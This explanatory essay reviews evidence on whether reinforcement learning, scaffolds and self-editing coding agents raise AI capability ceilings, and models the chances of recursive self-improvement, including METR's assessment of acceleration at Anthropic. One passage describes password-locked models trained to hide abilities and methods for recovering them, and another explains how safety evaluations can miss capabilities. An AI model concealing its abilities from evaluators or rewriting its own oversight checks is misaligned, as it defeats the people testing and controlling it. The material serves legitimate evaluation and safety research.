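On the chained questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score with one try, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The original and trained models scored about the same with four tries, and the trained model scored higher with more. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do when a task requires chained searches.

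The 5-to-1 result is weak evidence for that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The mathematics problems were unrelated to the training, yet the model solved three it had failed before and failed three it had solved. Imitating search solutions apparently let it solve five more mathematics problems, as large a change as the one on chained questions. The result also depends on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the model solved 78 chained questions, only one more than before training.

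The contrast with imitation is stronger. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 9 chained questions that the copy trained by imitation did not, and the reverse happened once. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, although this is the most striking of several comparisons. Both copies trained on the same 200 questions, so the difference must come from how they learned.

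Imitation may have done badly because its examples were so uniform. In 64 tries at a chained question, the original model used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the version trained by reinforcement learning about 46, and the version trained by imitation about 15. More varied examples might have worked better, as DeepSeek-R1's solutions did for Yue and colleagues' model.

Imitation can also produce most of the improvement. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on diagnosing simulated faults in AI training runs. Imitating 1,200 correct examples raised the score on hard cases from about 0.31 to 0.79, while a short run of reinforcement learning alone barely changed it. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation gained at most a third of a percentage point. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every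 try, so there were few better attempts to reward. The study was tiny, costing under $9, but it shows that neither method is always better.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting. In all five chained questions that only the reinforcement-learning version solved, the original model had found the right information in its first search but failed to use it properly in the second. The original model assigned high probability to the trained model's searches and somewhat lower probability to its reasoning about the results. Training seems to have made a good way of using search results more common.

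This explanation doesn't fit the study's definition of expansion, which requires a problem that the original model could never solve, even with unlimited tries. Reweighting can't make a zero chance positive, but it can raise a success rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, which lifts the chance of at least one success in 64 tries from 12% to 96%. The study is therefore tentative evidence that training raised the ceiling at 64 tries, not that it added an ability the original model wholly lacked.

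### From small experiments to frontier models

Developers train leading models on a much larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes reinforcement learning on software engineering, office work, search, mathematics, science and many other tasks at once. The training used a batch size of 8,192, with 16 tries per problem and answers of up to 64,000 tokens. Each of Zhai and colleagues' updates used 16 tries in total, so each of NVIDIA's used at least 500 times as many.

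A training run of any size needs an occasional success, but a larger run is more likely to get one. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving each of 500 related problems. With 16 tries at each, it can expect about eight successes, and what it learns from them may help with the other problems. With only two problems per update, an update would usually contain no successes. Large runs also include more tasks with tools, which can give the model information it did not have at the start.

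The finding that gains are small is less likely to hold for larger models. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with at least 7 billion weights had more reach than any smaller one. Strict marking explains some of that difference. For six of the nine physics problems that the 32-billion-weight model appeared to add most convincingly, only the form of the answer differed. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size. A 30-billion-weight model's gains from joined problems are better evidence that reinforcement learning can teach larger models to combine skills, but that model has only about 1% as many weights as Kimi K3.

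Outsiders cannot repeat these comparisons on the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies don't release the weights from before and after reinforcement learning. A finished model's high score doesn't show whether reinforcement learning added abilities, since they may have come from pre-training, imitation or reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight model learned little from 200 questions, but a frontier model might learn more from millions.

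## Improving the program around an unchanged model

Developers can make a system far more capable without changing any weights, and so can outsiders who cannot retrain the model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold, the program around the model, into tools, context, memory, skills and the code that coordinates them. Context is the text the model receives for one call, including the prompt. Memory keeps information between calls, and skills are saved instructions for a particular kind of job.

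Letting a model work for longer also helps in many cases. Chen and colleagues cite research in which using extra computation for revision and search could beat using it for a larger model. The extra work does not always improve what needs improving, though. They also cite a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and was less consistent at improving faithfulness to the original.

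### Many copies at work

A developer can also run many copies of one model at once. Sunehag cites the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026. They wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a century.

A single agent might not have needed so much text, because teams use tokens on coordination. Sunehag cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, based on OpenAI's published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents. To reach the same score on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of software security, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents shared the writing equally and worked at the same speed, four would finish in about half the time one agent takes, and sixteen in about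 a quarter.

A team can therefore do better than a single agent when time is limited, but worse when the number of tokens is limited. The technology news site The Decoder reports a similar result from Stanford University, where researchers compared single agents with five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With equal computation, the single agent did at least as well as the teams. The researchers think this is because agents can lose information whenever they pass work to each other.

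### The Darwin Gödel Machine

People write most scaffolds, but a scaffold is code, so a coding agent can rewrite its own. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test and keeps a growing archive of agents instead of a single current version.

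The first agent in the archive was deliberately simple. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed, and had two tools. One ran commands and the other viewed or replaced whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
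3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but favours agents with high scores and few offspring. If α is an agent's score and *n* is the number of its working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

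1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that scores 50% and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. This gives weak agents a chance to produce better descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. (For Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks.) On SWE-bench the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. They also ran three restricted versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

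| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the system gained 19 of the 30 points even when the first agent made every edit to its descendants' code. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11, which is reasonable evidence that better agents were also better editors. About half the agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with a third when the editor was fixed. But the full run cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. With equal spending, the difference might have been smaller.

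The highest score in a long search also tends to be partly luck. The 38% on Polyglot was measured on 50 tasks, and when Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent on the full benchmark, it scored 30.7%. That is still more than double the first agent's 14.2%.

The improvements were ones a programmer might make. The agent could now view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of the gain therefore came from doing more work per task, which in Sunehag's terms moves a system along its profile. The better editing tool, however, could reduce the work needed.

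The o1 model saw the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements, so the new code could have been tailored to them. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The scaffold from the SWE-bench search also doubled the score on Polyglot, which that search had never used, to 28.9%. Results with other models were mixed. On SWE-bench, the same scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 23% to 33% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19% to 59.5%. The scaffold from the Polyglot search raised either Claude model's score by little more than one point, or about three of 225 tasks.

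### Newer self-editing agents

An agent's score may not predict how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent partly by its descendants' performance, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task rather than waiting for a separate search.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence before each edit. In the original system, each edit started from one failed attempt, which might have failed for reasons specific to that task. The new system also lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its own attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. If an agent fails two unrelated tasks because it never ran the tests, for example, the scaffold is a likely cause. If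 an agent from another branch solved the same task, that agent's record may show what to do differently.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that its method raised the Polyglot score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. With the same Qwen model, the method scored 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used a different model, so these scores do not show how much of the difference came from the better search.

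All these systems keep some of the machinery for improvement fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote o1's instructions for diagnosing failures, and the agents could not change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put the code that proposes improvements into the same editable program as the code that does the tasks. The resulting system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the earlier system had struggled. It gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the system could not change them.

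### Elicitation for the weights, expansion for the agent

Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine raised a ceiling depends on what counts as the system. If the system is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its weights fixed, any scaffold is a permitted way to use it. The model could have scored 50% from the start with the right scaffold, so the search was elicitation. If the system is the first agent, with both its code and weights fixed, the search was expansion because it produced a different agent with a higher ceiling. This assumes the first agent could not have reached 50% within the same budget per task.

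*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to take the agent's side of this seriously. The task is to determine whether any route on a map of one-way streets leads from one place to another. The model can only tell whether a street runs directly from A to B. Together, the model and scaffold solve every map, because the scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached, uses the model to find which streets leave each of them, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of places.

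Gai and colleagues prove that a language model with a fixed number of layers cannot do this alone for maps of every size if it writes only a short chain of reasoning. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about which problems such networks can solve, and lets the number of weights and the length of the reasoning grow only moderately with the map. The model and scaffold together have an ability that the model lacks, but in this example the scaffold does all the searching and the model only looks up streets, so a printed street list could replace the model.

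In an experiment with competition mathematics, Gai and colleagues used a scaffold that had a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights write separate solutions, then combine groups of them into better ones. The scaffold scored 43.6% with 85 calls to the model. When they trained the same model to reproduce the whole process in one long answer, its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. Longer reasoning can also close it. In a test of arithmetic, a model that wrote out enough steps matched and then passed a model with a scaffold.

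A scaffold can also contain most of the skill a task requires. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were about what people believe, such as where someone will look for keys that were moved in their absence. The strong models could practise on 5% of the questions, and the best scaffold raised the weaker model's average score from 49% to 91%.

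Most of that gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing the right answer format. Asking the weaker model to reason for longer or make more attempts contributed less. On one of the four tests, the strong models found rules that could work out the answers, so it would be misleading to say that GPT-5.4-mini had this ability all along. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold, by contrast, much of the skill was still in the model, since the scaffold's score on SWE-bench ranged from 33% to 59.5% depending on which model it used.

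### How much ability goes unused

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into a common unit, the amount of training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose developers train a model with computation *C* and then add a better prompt. If a model without that prompt would need computation *C*′ to match the new score, then

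compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

A gain of 5 means that the prompt improved performance on this test as much as five times the training computation would have. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from published results, which often gave only a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 at mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was more than 20.

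| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on several tests | the same |

The first three do not change the weights. Toolformer needed further training, but this took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5 on at least one test. These gains do not measure general ability, because more training usually helps with many tasks, while a calculator helps with few.

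Those estimates are now three years old and concern much weaker models. More recently, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's results that letting a reasoning model think for longer, with 100 times more computation per answer, improves scores as much as 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

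With its new scaffold, Liu and colleagues' Qwen model beat GPT-5 on Polyglot, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 is about 117 times larger. That size difference is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the two models also differ in age and training, and GPT-5's score came from a public leaderboard, where it ran without the new scaffold.

None of these methods shows how much ability remains unused after the best known enhancement. To study that, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and other researchers trained such models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. If a model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises the score without the password to 55% has recovered nine-tenths of the hidden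 ability.

Training on a few good worked examples often recovered the hidden ability in full, and it could recover other hidden abilities too. Reinforcement learning often worked when there were no examples, but less reliably. These results are encouraging for developers, who can retrain their own models before release, but less so for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the examples. An ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may also be easier to recover than one that no prompt has ever drawn out.

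### What a safety test can miss

A safety test can miss abilities that its testers fail to elicit. Someone who used the first agent's scaffold to test how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix software would have seen it score 19%, and might have concluded that it was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 20%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three times as many tasks with a scaffold that already existed for the older model. If the same happened in a test of breaking into computers, a model that looked harmless at release could become dangerous without any new training.

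Many people could discover a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Once somebody publishes a scaffold, others can use it for the price of running the model.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means taking precautions before a model reaches the level that seems dangerous. If a score of 70% on some test would be dangerous and later scaffolds might add 20 points, the precautions should start at 50%. Choosing the buffer's size is hard. The same scaffold added 10 points to o3-mini's score and 40 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and nobody could have predicted those gains from the models beforehand.

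Evaluators also try to bring out more of a model's ability during the test. Some developers test a version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. Another common method is to raise the token limit until the score stops rising. METR (2026) points out that this gives no definite answer if the score never levels off. Even when the score does level off, it might level off higher with a better scaffold.

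METR describes an alternative, reporting how much an agent has to spend to reach a fixed score. This helps in judging risk because it gives an idea of what an attacker would have to pay. The method produces a figure only if testers can get the model to that score.

Critics can reasonably object that gains from scaffolds level off. When the first agent made every edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress soon slowed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits their system. Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already stronger. If capable models need less help, the gap between their capabilities in a safety test and in later use should shrink.

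That may be true on tests where a strong model already scores well, since it has little room to improve. On harder tasks, the evidence suggests that stronger models gain more. Davidson and colleagues note that asking for step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, and that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than its predecessor did from a scaffold designed for that predecessor. So gains may level off for one model and start again with the next.

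Cheaper computing can also let an old model do more than it did in testing, because people can run it for longer than its testers could afford. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, though much of that fall comes from newer models. Evaluators may therefore have to retest models years after release.

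## When one improvement makes the next easier

A laboratory can go on raising the ceiling of its models for years even if every rise costs more than the last. An intelligence explosion requires something else, that each model makes its successor easier to build. Salvaggio quotes the passage from 1965 in which Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good's argument runs as follows:

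1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. Chiang's person with an IQ of 300 is a different case, because nobody designed that person. But Good compared the machine with any one person, however clever, and it takes a large organisation to build a modern AI model, so a machine that is a better designer than each of its builders may still not be better than all of them working together.

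One successful step doesn't guarantee a long series of them. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and the gains after that are 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never passes about 21%.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the premise that gains in intelligence yield proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can produce a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations at this rate, the latest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the first. This calculation assumes that intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

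Chalmers also discussed ways the premise could fail. Yampolskiy mentions one that Chalmers called a correlation obstacle, which is that the abilities we know how to amplify may not be the ones that make a good designer. For example, a model could gain 10% on every public benchmark and be no better at building models.

### Science has been improving itself for centuries

François Chollet, the engineer who created the programming library Keras, disputed Good's argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger system of body, culture and surroundings, so the other parts soon limit what a better brain can do. Science is already a self-improving system, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet Chollet judged that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace while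 the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

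In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. It surpassed human knowledge of Go by playing against itself, without a surrounding culture. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence depends on its surroundings, although Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AI research does not.

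In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues against the historical argument that the researchers who improved chips had the same kind of brain throughout, so the history of chips tells us little about what would happen if the researchers were software running on the chips. The figures for chips give this some support. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled what the researchers could do in a day, their output would have grown much faster than the difficulty. But chip research also needs factories and long experiments, which faster thinking would not have sped up as much.

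Yudkowsky also argues from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and the fossil record does not suggest that natural selection needed longer and longer for each gain. This is evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level. It is weaker evidence about improvement above that level, or about improvement by engineers rather than natural selection.

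Yampolskiy adds more theoretical objections. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate. A system may also be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain, and small errors may accumulate unnoticed over many generations. The physical limits are certain, but computers may be very far from reaching them. Incomplete self-understanding is less of a problem than it seems, because the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents by trying changes and keeping an archive of the results, without a full understanding of any of them. Unnoticed errors would still be a problem for that method.

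Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve some problem could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would count as part of its own solution. The program could then have solved the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if the budget covers the rewriting. When it doesn't, a program can raise its own ceiling, as with the chess endgame table.

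Thorstad and Yudkowsky both accept that it matters how much better each generation is at research compared with how much harder the remaining research has become. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky sorts the possible outcomes into "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", depending on how much each round of improvement yields.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag uses this balance to define recursive gain. The gain is positive when a system has helped build a successor that can either achieve another improvement of similar size with less work than the first system needed, or achieve a bigger improvement with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

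People often offer a different kind of evidence, that a new model can reach a fixed score with less work than an old one did. For example, a first model might need 100 units of work to produce a second, which raises a benchmark score from 50 to 60. Starting again from 50, the second model could do the same job with 40 units. This is a large gain in efficiency, but the laboratory now wants to get from 60 to 70. If the second model needs 150 units for that, the recursive gain is negative, even if the first model would have needed 300, because the new step is three times as hard as the last one and the second model is only twice as good a researcher as the first.

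Anthropic's test of speeding up training code kept the same task from one model to the next, so Claude's progress on it is good evidence that Claude has become better at one part of AI research. The test doesn't measure how much harder the rest of AI research has become.

Progress can also speed up without any recursive gain. In Sunehag's account, writing, printing and digital networks let more people share methods and work in parallel, so discoveries came faster even though each one took more total effort. Something similar may be happening with software. Sunehag cites figures from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, that show 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code will help train future models. When agents take over work from people, each improvement can require less human effort but more computation, which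 would speed up a laboratory that is short of people but not of chips.

### A small difference in a growth model

A simple model shows how finely balanced the outcome can be. Let *A* be the amount of AI research that a fixed set of chips can do in a day. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*E*^0.6 / *A*^*h*

where *E* is research effort and *h* describes how quickly progress gets harder. The exponent of 0.6 means that doubling the effort raises output by only 52%, since researchers duplicate one another's work and some tasks have to wait for others. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, then *E* rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

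*A*^(0.6 − *h*)

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(0.6 − *h*). With *h* = 0.5, this factor is 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With *h* = 0.75, the factor is 0.90, so the next doubling takes about 11% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 7% less | 11% more |
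| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement | 3 years 9 months | 8 years 4 months |

Because the chips are fixed, the computation spent on each doubling is proportional to the time it takes. The first column, where computation per doubling falls, therefore has positive recursive gain, and the second, where it rises, has negative recursive gain. The software in the second column still improves itself with no upper limit, but more and more slowly.

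In the first column, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many of them would fit into about seven and a half years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. The paper points out that in finite systems, friction normally slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The model is therefore useful for the first several doublings at most.

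The exponents are illustrations, not measurements, and nobody knows the real ones with enough precision to choose between the columns.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) works out a more general version. It divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which research gets harder. This ratio resembles the reproduction number of a disease. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if the ratio is above 1, and its effect dies away if the ratio is below 1. In the table, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in the first column and 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 in the second.

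In the basic model, a laboratory can't change this ratio just by working faster. Doubling the chips once would cut every doubling time in both columns by about a third, but each would still be 7% shorter or 11% longer than the one before, depending on the column. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and that a system may pass the threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating.

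Steadily adding chips has a larger effect. If the number of chips grows by 19% during each doubling of *A*, this cancels the slowdown in the second column. If the number of chips doubles each time, each doubling of *A* takes 27% less time than the last. Someone looking only at the dates would then see faster acceleration than in the first column, although progress from software alone would be slowing down.

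Burtsev's model also includes the time it takes to build and release each new AI model. If the ratio is 1.2 and a development cycle takes six months, a small improvement can grow by at most about 20% every six months, no matter how many chips the laboratory has. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle.

### Chips and waiting

The table treats research effort as a single quantity, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

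(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both human and AI work. If we use this product as the effort in the growth model, and better AI increases only the labour, the exponent of 0.6 shrinks to 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. Even with *h* = 0.5, each doubling then takes about an eighth longer than the one before, so there is no explosion. If better AI also proportionately reduces the compute each experiment needs, the exponent returns to 0.6. Much of the disagreement about an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

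Time can be as much of an obstacle as computing power. If a researcher spends five days preparing an experiment and the computer takes another five days to run it, AI that does the preparation instantly only doubles the pace. A laboratory can partly get round this by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping hopeless ones early. It can also speed up the runs, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini.

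Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that some improvements to algorithms may work only at a large scale. Small experiments could miss these. If many of the important improvements are like this, a laboratory with clever AI but no new chips would find them slowly or not at all.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence about a real laboratory comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free during the work.

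The central figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got only 1.4 when it added other developers' models, and it considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

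According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the whole change to one jump, at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models kept up the faster pace, which makes that explanation harder to believe.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by autumn 2026. However, it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change.

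Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on recursive gain, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the parts of the argument that distinguish a laboratory with better AI researchers from one that is just doing more work. There is some reason to trust METR, since it took no money and openly described the redactions, but it also acknowledged that criticising them could lead companies to deny it access in future.

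### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation of research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, working from the private version of that document, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic believed its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

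On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a safety document published a day earlier, the company had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the safety document covers a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

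The filing comes from people who have seen the unredacted data. It is good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but weaker evidence that recursive gain has already occurred. A company selling shares may benefit from predicting rapid progress, although investors can sue if it misleads them.

### How much labour does a doubling take?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models become more capable through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally supplies half the growth in capability and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total pace. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up is real and due to AI, Cotra uses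 a range of two to three.

Algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for the autumn of 2026 is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

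Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the amount of code they produce is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which depends heavily on the assumption about the value of a line.

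Even if Cotra's estimate is right, it gives some reason to doubt an explosion, because ten times the labour produced only about twice the progress. To double the pace again in the same way, the next models would have to multiply researchers' labour by a similar factor, and so would the models after them. Cotra still thinks the process could compound extremely fast, because AI's usefulness to researchers is rising fast.

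Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments so that they can test their extra ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double software progress if compute for experiments stayed fixed, but only twofold if that compute also doubled. Tadepalli concludes that, counting this extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments may take up a growing share of a laboratory's chips while the main training runs keep growing at the same rate.

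Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better AI. Taking METR's report at face value, Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first stage. The second is less certain. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of compute is evidence against the severe bottleneck some economists expected from the start, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately and still regards one as "far from inevitable".

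Tadepalli's argument also matters here. If extra computing power for experiments produced much of the acceleration, the second stage has not yet been tested under the conditions of an explosion on fixed chips, where computing power would not grow.

### The laboratory as the self

Salvaggio's question about what the "self" is matters in practice here, because the calculation includes the number of chips, the amount of money and the number of people in the loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on AI hardware by about 2.5. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these multiply to roughly elevenfold growth a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about 45% of that growth, and chip makers and investors contribute the other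 55%.

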